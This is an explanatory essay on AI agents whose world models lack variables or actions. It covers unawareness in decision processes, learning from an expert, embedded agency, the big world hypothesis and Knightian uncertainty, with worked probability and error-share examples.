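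Two similar-looking formulas fall on opposite sides of the line. Suppose attempt t succeeds with probability 1/t, starting from the second attempt because the formula would make the first one certain to succeed. After attempt n, the chance of still not having found the action is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n,

which falls to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, each factor 1 − 1/t² equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t². Nearly everything cancels again, but the product is now

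(n + 1)/(2n),

which never falls below one half. The table adds a search with a constant 1 per cent chance, also starting from the second attempt.

| Last attempt | Not yet found, chance 1/t | Not yet found, chance 1/t² | Not yet found, chance always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.004% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% | practically nil |

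The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound, though it reaches only 13.4 after a million attempts. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 0.645.

Halpern and colleagues apply the 1/t² case to an agent that knows that exactly one better action exists and knows its reward. If the known action has a reward of 1 and the missing one has a reward of 3, no algorithm can have an expected average reward above 2. The agent's allowance for options it hasn't thought of is as accurate as possible, but it still has an even chance of never finding the action. They compare the agent's situation to knowing that a proof of a famous conjecture would be valuable without knowing the proof.

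Even when success is certain in the end, it may take too long. With a constant 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the agent needs about 229 more attempts to cut the chance of failure tenfold. With a chance of 1/t on attempt t, it must increase its total number of attempts tenfold. If the sum of the chances grows more slowly, like the logarithm of a logarithm, the time required becomes exponential. An agent with a fixed deadline should also care about its early chances. After ten attempts, the constant 1 per cent search is far more likely to have failed than the 1/t² search, although only the constant one is sure to succeed eventually.

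### Better planning and better searching

The impossibility result holds however much the agent computes, even if it knows every state, the number of actions, the effects of all the actions on its list and the highest possible reward. Adding the missing action would prevent the loss, but more planning with the known actions would not.

A more capable agent might be more likely to discover what it is unaware of. Halpern and colleagues note that a sophisticated mathematician understands the space she is searching better than a beginner does. In chess, they treat exploring as thinking, so extra computation means more searching. The language models that proposed hidden variables for Ji and colleagues' simulated systems also searched partly by reasoning.

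How much this helps depends on how the chances change. Doubling every chance from 1/t² to 2/t² lowers the probability of never finding the action from 50 to about 22 per cent. That is a large practical gain, but multiplying the chances by a constant can't bring the probability to zero unless it makes some attempt certain to succeed. Otherwise, to remove the risk, greater capability would have to keep the chances from falling so quickly as the search goes on.

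Designers can sometimes give an agent a constant chance of discovering new actions. In Halpern and colleagues' example of learning to fly a helicopter, engineers can divide the possible control inputs into a finite set. Trying these at random gives a constant chance of discovery, so the agent can learn to fly nearly as well as possible in a reasonable time. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the approach to a humanoid robot learning to walk, where the set of possible movements is huge and most of them end in a fall. In both cases the useful actions are already in the set being searched, so the agent can find them without a new concept. The first pump controller has a harder problem, because no combination of "run" and "leave off" amounts to reading a thermometer.

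URMAX also needs the discovery chances as an input, because it explores in each state until they add up to a set total and then stops exploring there. An agent that has no idea what it is missing will find it hard to estimate its chances of finding it. Even a long run of failures is good evidence that nothing is missing only if the search was likely to find what was there. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that there is one more action to find. If its chances of discovery are 1/t, then after attempt 100 it should put the probability that the action exists at about 1 per cent. If they are 1/t², the probability should still be about 34 per cent, and it will never fall below a third however many more attempts fail.

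### Learning missing variables from an expert

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), an agent can ask someone who knows what it is missing. The agent describes each state using several variables, such as whether it is raining, and learns which variables affect which. It may begin unaware of some variables and actions, and it cannot observe a variable until it becomes aware of it.

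The expert mostly leaves the agent to learn by itself. It speaks only if some time has passed since its last advice, the agent is either doing worse than the best possible result by more than a set tolerance or taking too long to finish, and a better action was available. It then tells the agent which action would have been better in the last step. If the agent didn't know about that action, the agent adds it to its list of options.

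The agent discovers variables through contradictions. Suppose such an expert told the first pump controller on Monday that it should have run the pump, and on Tuesday that it should have left it off. The two mornings look identical to the controller. Because it assumes the expert is always right, it infers that something it cannot see was different. It asks which variable had different values on the two days, and the expert answers "temperature". The agent also asks for help when states that look the same bring different rewards, because in this model the true state determines the reward exactly.

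When an agent discovers a new variable, it has no record of that variable's past values. In Innes and Lascarides's method, the agent discards its old counts but keeps the conclusions it drew from them. Suppose it gives 80 per cent of the weight to one account of what affects the pump and 20 per cent to another. When it learns about temperature, it moves a tenth of each weight to a version of the same account that includes temperature. The weights become 72 and 18 per cent without temperature and 8 and 2 per cent with it, and the agent then uses new observations to update all four. Bayes' rule alone could not produce this change, because the two new versions started with no weight. Economists have a theory of such changes, reverse Bayesianism, in which the set of hypotheses grows with awareness.

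The agent's average shortfall from the best policy is guaranteed to drop eventually to the expert's tolerance or lower, whatever the agent knew at first. This requires that every variable matter for the choice of action in at least one situation, and that the best policy always end the task. In terms of the discovery condition, the expert keeps the chance of discovery from fading for as long as the agent performs badly enough to be corrected.

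Innes and Lascarides tested the method on two standard problems:

| | Coffee-Robot | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy coffee and deliver it, preferably without getting wet | Shape, paint and connect parts to the quality demanded |
| Variables known at the start | 1 of 6 | 1 of 14 |
| Actions known at the start | 1 of 4 | 4 of 14 |
| Combinations of state and action | 256 | 774,144 |
| Length and number of runs | 1,000 steps, 50 runs | 10,000 steps, 20 runs |

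In both tasks, the agent reached the best policy. An agent that threw away what it had learned each time it discovered something new took longer. The expert's tolerance mattered more in the factory, where there was more to discover. In the coffee task, a robot with a very tolerant expert typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it did well enough without one that the expert saw no need to mention the option.

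Every learning agent in these experiments had help from an expert, so the results do not show what the agent could have discovered alone. The agent could infer from a contradiction that a variable was missing, but the expert supplied the variable. Innes and Lascarides assume that this expert knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and communicates in a formal language that the agent understands. The method suits gaps like the one in Tempe, where people knew about jaywalkers but the software did not account for them. It could not have helped Kelvin, because nobody he could have asked knew about radioactivity.

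### Robots that learn words, and states nobody listed

Later systems learn from instructions closer to ordinary speech. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023) describes a robot that has to wipe up almonds gently and slowly but wipe off marker quickly and firmly. The robot can measure speed and force, but at first has no categories such as "gently". It learns what these words mean from a teacher's corrections, such as "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". This teacher also always tells the truth.

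*SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a user asks a robot to put two granny smith apples in a basket, but the robot has never encountered the concept "granny smith". The robot has to learn the concept during the task, though it still gets the concept from the user. The project page reports tests with simulated blocks and real fruit, in which agents that analysed the logical meaning of the conversation could also correct their initial false beliefs.

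In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns without a teacher. It starts out aware of all its actions but only some of the states. When it reaches a new state, it gives that state the average value of the states it was already aware of, then learns from experience. They prove that the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

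The proof requires a minimum chance of reaching any state from any other, whatever the agent does. If there are 10,000 episodes of ten steps, and the chance of missing a given state in the first 100 episodes is 1 per cent, that minimum is about 0.46 per cent at every step. The agent then only has to wait to discover new states. In most real environments, some states are reachable only through particular actions, and an agent that avoids those actions would never find them. Zhu and colleagues also assume that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one, which puts no limit on how bad they can be. The agent returns to its starting state with each episode, so it can keep learning after even the worst discovery.

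## Agents smaller than the world they act in

The agents in the theories of unawareness happen to lack a concept. Other researchers ask whether any agent that is part of the world must have an incomplete model of it, however capable the agent becomes. If so, some omissions would be permanent, though not necessarily dangerous.

### A player outside the game and an agent inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can model the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. As he plays, he rules out the games that don't match what he sees, and the true one remains.

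An agent inside the world it is trying to change is smaller than that world, so it cannot store the world in full detail. The agent is also part of the world, so a complete model would have to include a complete model of the agent. That model of itself alone would be as big as the agent, leaving no room for anything else.

Bayesian learning normally works the way Alexei does, starting with a list of possible worlds. Many of its guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true world is on the list with a probability above zero. This assumption fails for Emmy because she cannot list even one world that is correct in every detail. It also failed for the first pump controller, but an engineer could have repaired that model by adding temperature, whereas no added variable would make Emmy's list complete.

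Some guarantees hold without realizability. If an agent gives a hypothesis a starting probability of π, its total prediction loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than ln(1/π). Suppose the first pump controller gives a failure rate of 1.49 per cent a starting probability of one in a thousand. Over its whole life, it can do at most 6.9 nats worse than a forecaster who used that rate from the beginning. But this guarantee applies only to hypotheses on the agent's list. A forecaster who uses the thermometer does better than the fixed-rate forecaster by 0.0151 nats a day on average, or 151 nats after 10,000 days, and the gap keeps growing.

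Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without this guarantee. The agent's beliefs may swing forever between wrong hypotheses, as in the fair coin example. Its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of averages can be wrong by any amount. It may also misjudge hidden variables and be wrong about what causes what.

A longer list of possible environments helps, and the best-known attempt at a complete list is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Its predictions therefore fall behind those of any ℓ-bit program by at most ℓ bits in total. However, no computer could run AIXI, so it has to be more powerful than any of the worlds it considers. The guarantee also covers only predictions, and according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing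 proofs that AIXI chooses good actions still assume realizability.

Being inside the world causes a further problem when others react to the agent's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the route of an unfinished road, whose builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else. No map that names one route can be right, however much the mapmaker knows. Game theorists handle such cases with randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability one third gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Demski and Garrabrant describe general solutions for agents that learn about one another, but these require unlimited processing power.

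The paper is an informal survey of unsolved problems. It explains why the standard theory of rational belief does not fit an agent inside the world, but it does not prove that such an agent must make harmful mistakes.

### A finite agent in an endless grid

In 2024 Javed and Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent may be too small to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one. For example, a pump controller whose model has no room for temperature could estimate the pump's failure rate from the last few days, which would help during a long cold spell.

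Researchers studying this idea have usually limited the agent by hand, for instance by capping its memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the agent's place inside its environment. The environments they consider can carry out any computation, and every part follows the same local rule.

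Conway's Game of Life is one such environment. It is an endless grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An observer must know the colours in a 3 by 3 block to predict its centre cell one step ahead. Predicting k steps ahead requires a block of (2k + 1)² cells, which is 40,401 cells for 100 steps.

Because the grid can carry out any computation, a finite patch of it can in principle act as an agent. Some of its cells receive an input x, some display an output y, and the rest hold an internal state θ. At each step the agent computes

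y = π(x; θ) and θ′ = u(x; θ),

where π is its rule for acting, u is its rule for learning and θ′ is its next internal state. Everything outside the patch is an environment that the agent can see only in part.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent always has limited capacity, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, a patch with ten internal cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot generate a pattern that takes 1,025 steps to repeat. Adding an eleventh cell doubles this limit, but any patch with a finite number of cells still has a limit.

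Their main theorem concerns a measure they call interactivity:

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, first from nothing and then with the past available. An agent that repeats one action scores near zero because its future is simple. One that behaves at random also scores near zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable. For an agent of capacity C, the highest possible score lies between

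αC − constant and C + constant,

where α is a fraction below one. Greater capacity therefore raises the score that an agent can reach, but no finite capacity removes the limit. A second theorem uses a version of the score based on the agent's own prediction errors, and states that an agent trying to maximise it does worse if it stops learning.

The weak point in the proof of the upper limit is its assumption that the agent produces the whole sequence. The paper defines the sequence to include inputs, which may come from a much more complex outside world. The argument is more convincing for an agent that observes only itself, like the one Lewandowski and colleagues built for their experiment.

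That agent had no outside environment. At each step, a neural network took the agent's previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next one. A simple linear predictor tried to forecast the actions to come. To score a plan of ten actions, the researchers compared two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that kept learning:

score = Σ (frozen copy's error² − learning copy's error²).

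If the squared errors add up to 5 for the frozen copy and 2 for the learning copy, the score is 3. The network therefore had to find behaviour that was hard to predict at first but easy to learn.

Deep linear networks kept their scores up by producing actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. Networks with the usual non-linear units (ReLUs) collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. Making the linear networks wider helped slightly, and making them deeper helped a great deal, though no network in the experiment had more than four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say that unstable training could partly explain the difference between the linear and ReLU networks. The experiment supports the claim that capacity helps, at least in one kind of network, but it can't show which features of an outside world an agent would miss.

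The proofs can't show this either. They establish that for every agent there is some behaviour beyond it. This doesn't imply that any single behaviour is beyond every agent, since a large enough patch can produce any given repeating pattern. The proofs also don't address harm. The pump controller only needs to distinguish warm from cold, which takes a single bit, so an agent could leave out nearly all of an endless world and still run the pump perfectly.

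### Can a part hold a compressed model of the whole?

A small agent might still have a complete model if the world has a short description. The rule for the Game of Life fits in a sentence, and a patch of cells could easily store it. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe but be able to work out the consequences only roughly.

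That agent's errors would come from too little computation. This is a real objection to the claim that an agent inside the world must have variables missing from its world model, because being smaller than the world does not by itself make an agent leave a variable out.

But the starting state may not compress as well as the rule does. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of n black or white cells, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one pattern in a thousand can have such a description. Our world is far more regular than a typical random pattern, but an agent would still need the details of its own surroundings.

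Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the environment may take several steps to carry out one step of an agent inside it. An agent that tried to simulate its surroundings cell by cell would then also fall behind them.

In practice, agents use simpler models of things such as tables and chairs. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, links such concepts to "pockets of reducibility", parts of a complicated process where there is a short cut to the answer. These short cuts make a small model useful, but the model still leaves variables out. A model of tables and chairs has no variable for woodworm, so an agent using it can overlook woodworm even if it knows the physics of every atom in the table, much as the physicist tracking the asteroid left out Jupiter. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probability theory gives little guidance on when to switch from a rough model to a more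 exact one.

### Must an agent know in advance what matters?

The other objection is that an agent needs only a model that is adequate in Ord and colleagues' sense, not a complete one. The usual reply is that the agent must first know which features matter, and it may lack that knowledge.

The pump example shows that the reply is too strong. Suppose a controller records a thousand yes-or-no features every day without knowing which of them affect the pump. One is whether the day is cold. Each of the others is true on ten days in a thousand and is unrelated to failures. In 1,000 days, about ten will be cold, and the pump will fail on about five of those. For an irrelevant feature, the chance of five or more failures on its ten days is about one in six million, so the chance that any of the 999 irrelevant features has that many is about one in 6,000. The controller can therefore pick out temperature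 without having suspected it beforehand.

The controller does have to record temperature, though, and an agent with limited memory must choose what to record before it knows what will be useful. The record must also include some cold days. The search becomes much harder if failures depend on a combination of features. A thousand features form about 166 million groups of three. If the features in each group also occurred together on ten days, about 28 irrelevant groups would show five or more failures by chance, so the controller would need a longer record to find the right one.

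So the reply holds when the deciding feature is unrecorded, has never varied, or is hidden among too many combinations, but it doesn't cover everything an agent doesn't yet understand.

An agent can sometimes also act well without knowing what matters. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes an unfamiliar mushroom that resembles several edible ones. A network trained on known mushrooms may classify it as safe, but the sensible choice is not to eat it. Similarly, an aircraft with spare fuel can cope with many surprises that nobody has listed. But such caution has drawbacks. A pump controller that stopped for every unfamiliar reading would lose a day's earnings each time, and in a crisis, doing nothing may be unsafe.

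### Why gaps might persist

Some variables that will matter in the future do not exist yet. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* gives the example of someone 200 years ago trying to guess which science would be moving fastest in 2023. They could have reserved some probability for sciences not yet invented, but they would almost certainly not have thought of computer science. Lehman and colleagues argue that such novelty never stops, because what happens next depends on billions of inventive people acting in a complicated world. If AI speeds up invention, unprecedented situations should also arrive faster, though this is an inference.

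AI systems also change the world they have to predict. Lehman and colleagues note that language models fill the web with new pages and make new applications possible, and that people then adjust. This suggests that agents with more freedom to act will cause more such changes and meet more situations that their training did not cover.

Some of the changes come from opponents. According to Lehman and colleagues, each evolving species is part of the environment of others, so an adaptation in one creates unforeseen problems for others. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines an open-ended system as one that keeps surprising an observer even as the observer learns. The attackers that kept finding new ring patterns to use against KataGo are a small example, but their novelty was limited because the rules of Go never changed and every attack used the same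 stones.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) goes further and describes an argument that statistical reasoning can't be the core of an AI system because the world changes in too many unexpected ways. The argument's evidence is the slow progress of robots and self-driving cars. That evidence is weak, because progress in robotics could be slow for many other reasons, such as the cost of hardware and of collecting data.

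Lehman and colleagues describe the usual method of training AI systems as "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect the situations they expect, train a system to do well in them and then release it into a world that keeps changing. They argue that teaching a system to learn new tasks has the same limitation, because developers still choose the range of tasks. This implies that training does not reward a system for representing a variable that stayed constant in all the training situations or never affected the score.

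Their example is a robot that saves a little time on each task by driving its motors harder. The damage adds up over the robot's life, but most training treats each task as a separate episode with a fresh start, so motor wear barely affects the score. The engineers know that motors wear out, but the training doesn't teach the robot to allow for it.

Lehman and colleagues also suggest that stronger training could make a system more fragile, because it learns to exploit whatever its training world leaves out. They compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to lenders assuming that large numbers of risky loans would not fail together. Their claim remains a hypothesis, because they support it with a diagram and examples rather than measurements of how fragility changes with training.

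### Why gaps might shrink

Lehman and colleagues concede that very broad training data and large networks' ability to generalize cover a surprisingly wide range of situations. For ordinary business, they write, a system may not need to handle unknown unknowns at all. Many gaps concern things that somebody already knows, as engineers know that pumps freeze and that people cross roads away from crosswalks. A system that has learned from most of what people have written is less likely to lack such a concept, though it may still fail to use it.

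Language models have since improved on one of Lehman and colleagues' own examples, the ARC prize, a set of visual puzzles that look simple to people and that they said had "until recently" defeated language models. The puzzles require skills with little support in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5 per cent for that model on the first version of the test. This doesn't settle the argument, because developers had known for years what kind of puzzle to expect and could train for it. But it is a reason not to treat today's failures as permanent, and Lehman and colleagues themselves call the failures of current models a moving target.

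Lehman and colleagues also point out that language models learn from texts about unknown unknowns and from examples of people reasoning about them. A model might therefore become more careful if a user reminded it that its understanding could be incomplete. They suggest studying this, but they doubt that reasoning will be enough, because a system can reason just as fluently while ignoring what it doesn't know.

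A capable agent could also gather new data. It could run experiments to create the cold days missing from its record, or build instruments to measure things its original sensors miss. The history of science makes it plausible that AI agents will close many gaps this way, though this is an inference. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896 when uranium salts fogged his wrapped photographic plates while he was looking for something else. An instrument can therefore reveal a variable that its user has not conceived of. Usually, though, people build an instrument because they already suspect there is something to measure.

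New measurements are of little use without new concepts to explain them. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) divide adaptation into optimization, which improves a solution to a known problem, and open-ended search, which produces new kinds of solution and even new goals. They assign known unknowns to optimization and unknown unknowns to open-ended search. They cite work by Bramley and colleagues suggesting that people extend their picture of the world by varying their concepts blindly and keeping the variations that work.

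If that is right, a faster computer could try more concepts, so extra computation would help fill gaps. This is consistent with the computation question, because here the agent spends the computation on changing its world model. Hamidi and Deacon's argument is conceptual, and they do not test it on AI agents. Still, the strongest language models in Ji and colleagues' test built better models of unfamiliar systems. Whether a search for concepts eventually succeeds depends on how quickly its chances of discovery fall, as in Halpern and colleagues' condition.

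Lehman and colleagues would like AI developers to borrow more from evolution, which keeps trying different ways of living and discards those that fail. They mention zebra mussels, which reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and thrived in the unfamiliar waters. But we notice the species that succeed in a new place more than those that die there, and even trilobites died out after flourishing for over 200 million years. Evolution continues because it can lose most of its experiments and still have some left, but people would not accept that many failures from self-driving cars. Developers could instead let many varied systems fail in simulation, but the simulation would contain only the surprises that someone, or another program, had put into it.

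### New gaps against closed ones

The arguments on the two sides are mostly about different quantities. Those for persistence concern how quickly new gaps appear, and those for shrinkage concern how quickly agents close them. Suppose 100 new gaps appear each year and agents close half of the open ones. The number of open gaps then settles at

100 / 0.5 = 200.

If more capable agents close 80 per cent a year, the number falls to 125. If their activity also doubles the rate at which new gaps appear, it rises to 250. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate. They show that new gaps could keep appearing for ever while the total falls, and that faster learning does not guarantee fewer gaps.

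The damage may also grow faster than the number of gaps in an agent's world model. Lehman and colleagues note that developers train one system and then release many copies. If hundreds of self-driving cars meet the same rare weather on the same day, they may all fail together, even though developers trained them as if each failure were a separate event.

### Number and share

People who say that missing variables will become "the main problem" may mean that errors from missing variables will become more common, or only that they will make up a larger share of the errors that remain. The number of these errors can fall while their share rises. Suppose a system makes 90 errors from too little computation and 10 from missing variables. If a more capable version cuts the first kind tenfold and the second by half, 9 and 5 remain, and the share from missing variables rises from 10% to about 36%.

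| | Compute errors | Gap errors | Total | Gaps' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| More capable system | 9 | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| More capable system, used three times as much | 27 | 15 | 42 | 36% |
| More capable system, if gap errors also fell tenfold | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |

In the second row, gaps make up more than a third of the errors, although there are half as many gap errors as before. An investigator who looked only at the remaining failures might conclude that gaps were getting worse. In the third row, gap errors do increase, because people use the better system more. At these rates, gap errors exceed their original number once use more than doubles, while total errors do so only once use grows more than sevenfold.

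The share of failures that the right structure would have fixed doesn't have to rise. In Ji and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra had half as many of these failures as Kimi K3, but they made up about the same share of each model's failures.

Neither measure accounts for how serious the errors are. If a gap error does ten times as much damage as a compute error, total damage falls from 190 units in the first row to 59 in the second, while the share due to gaps rises from 53 to 85 per cent. A developer deciding what to repair next would look at the share due to gaps. Someone deciding whether the new system is safer than the old one would look at total damage and consider how much more people will use the new system.
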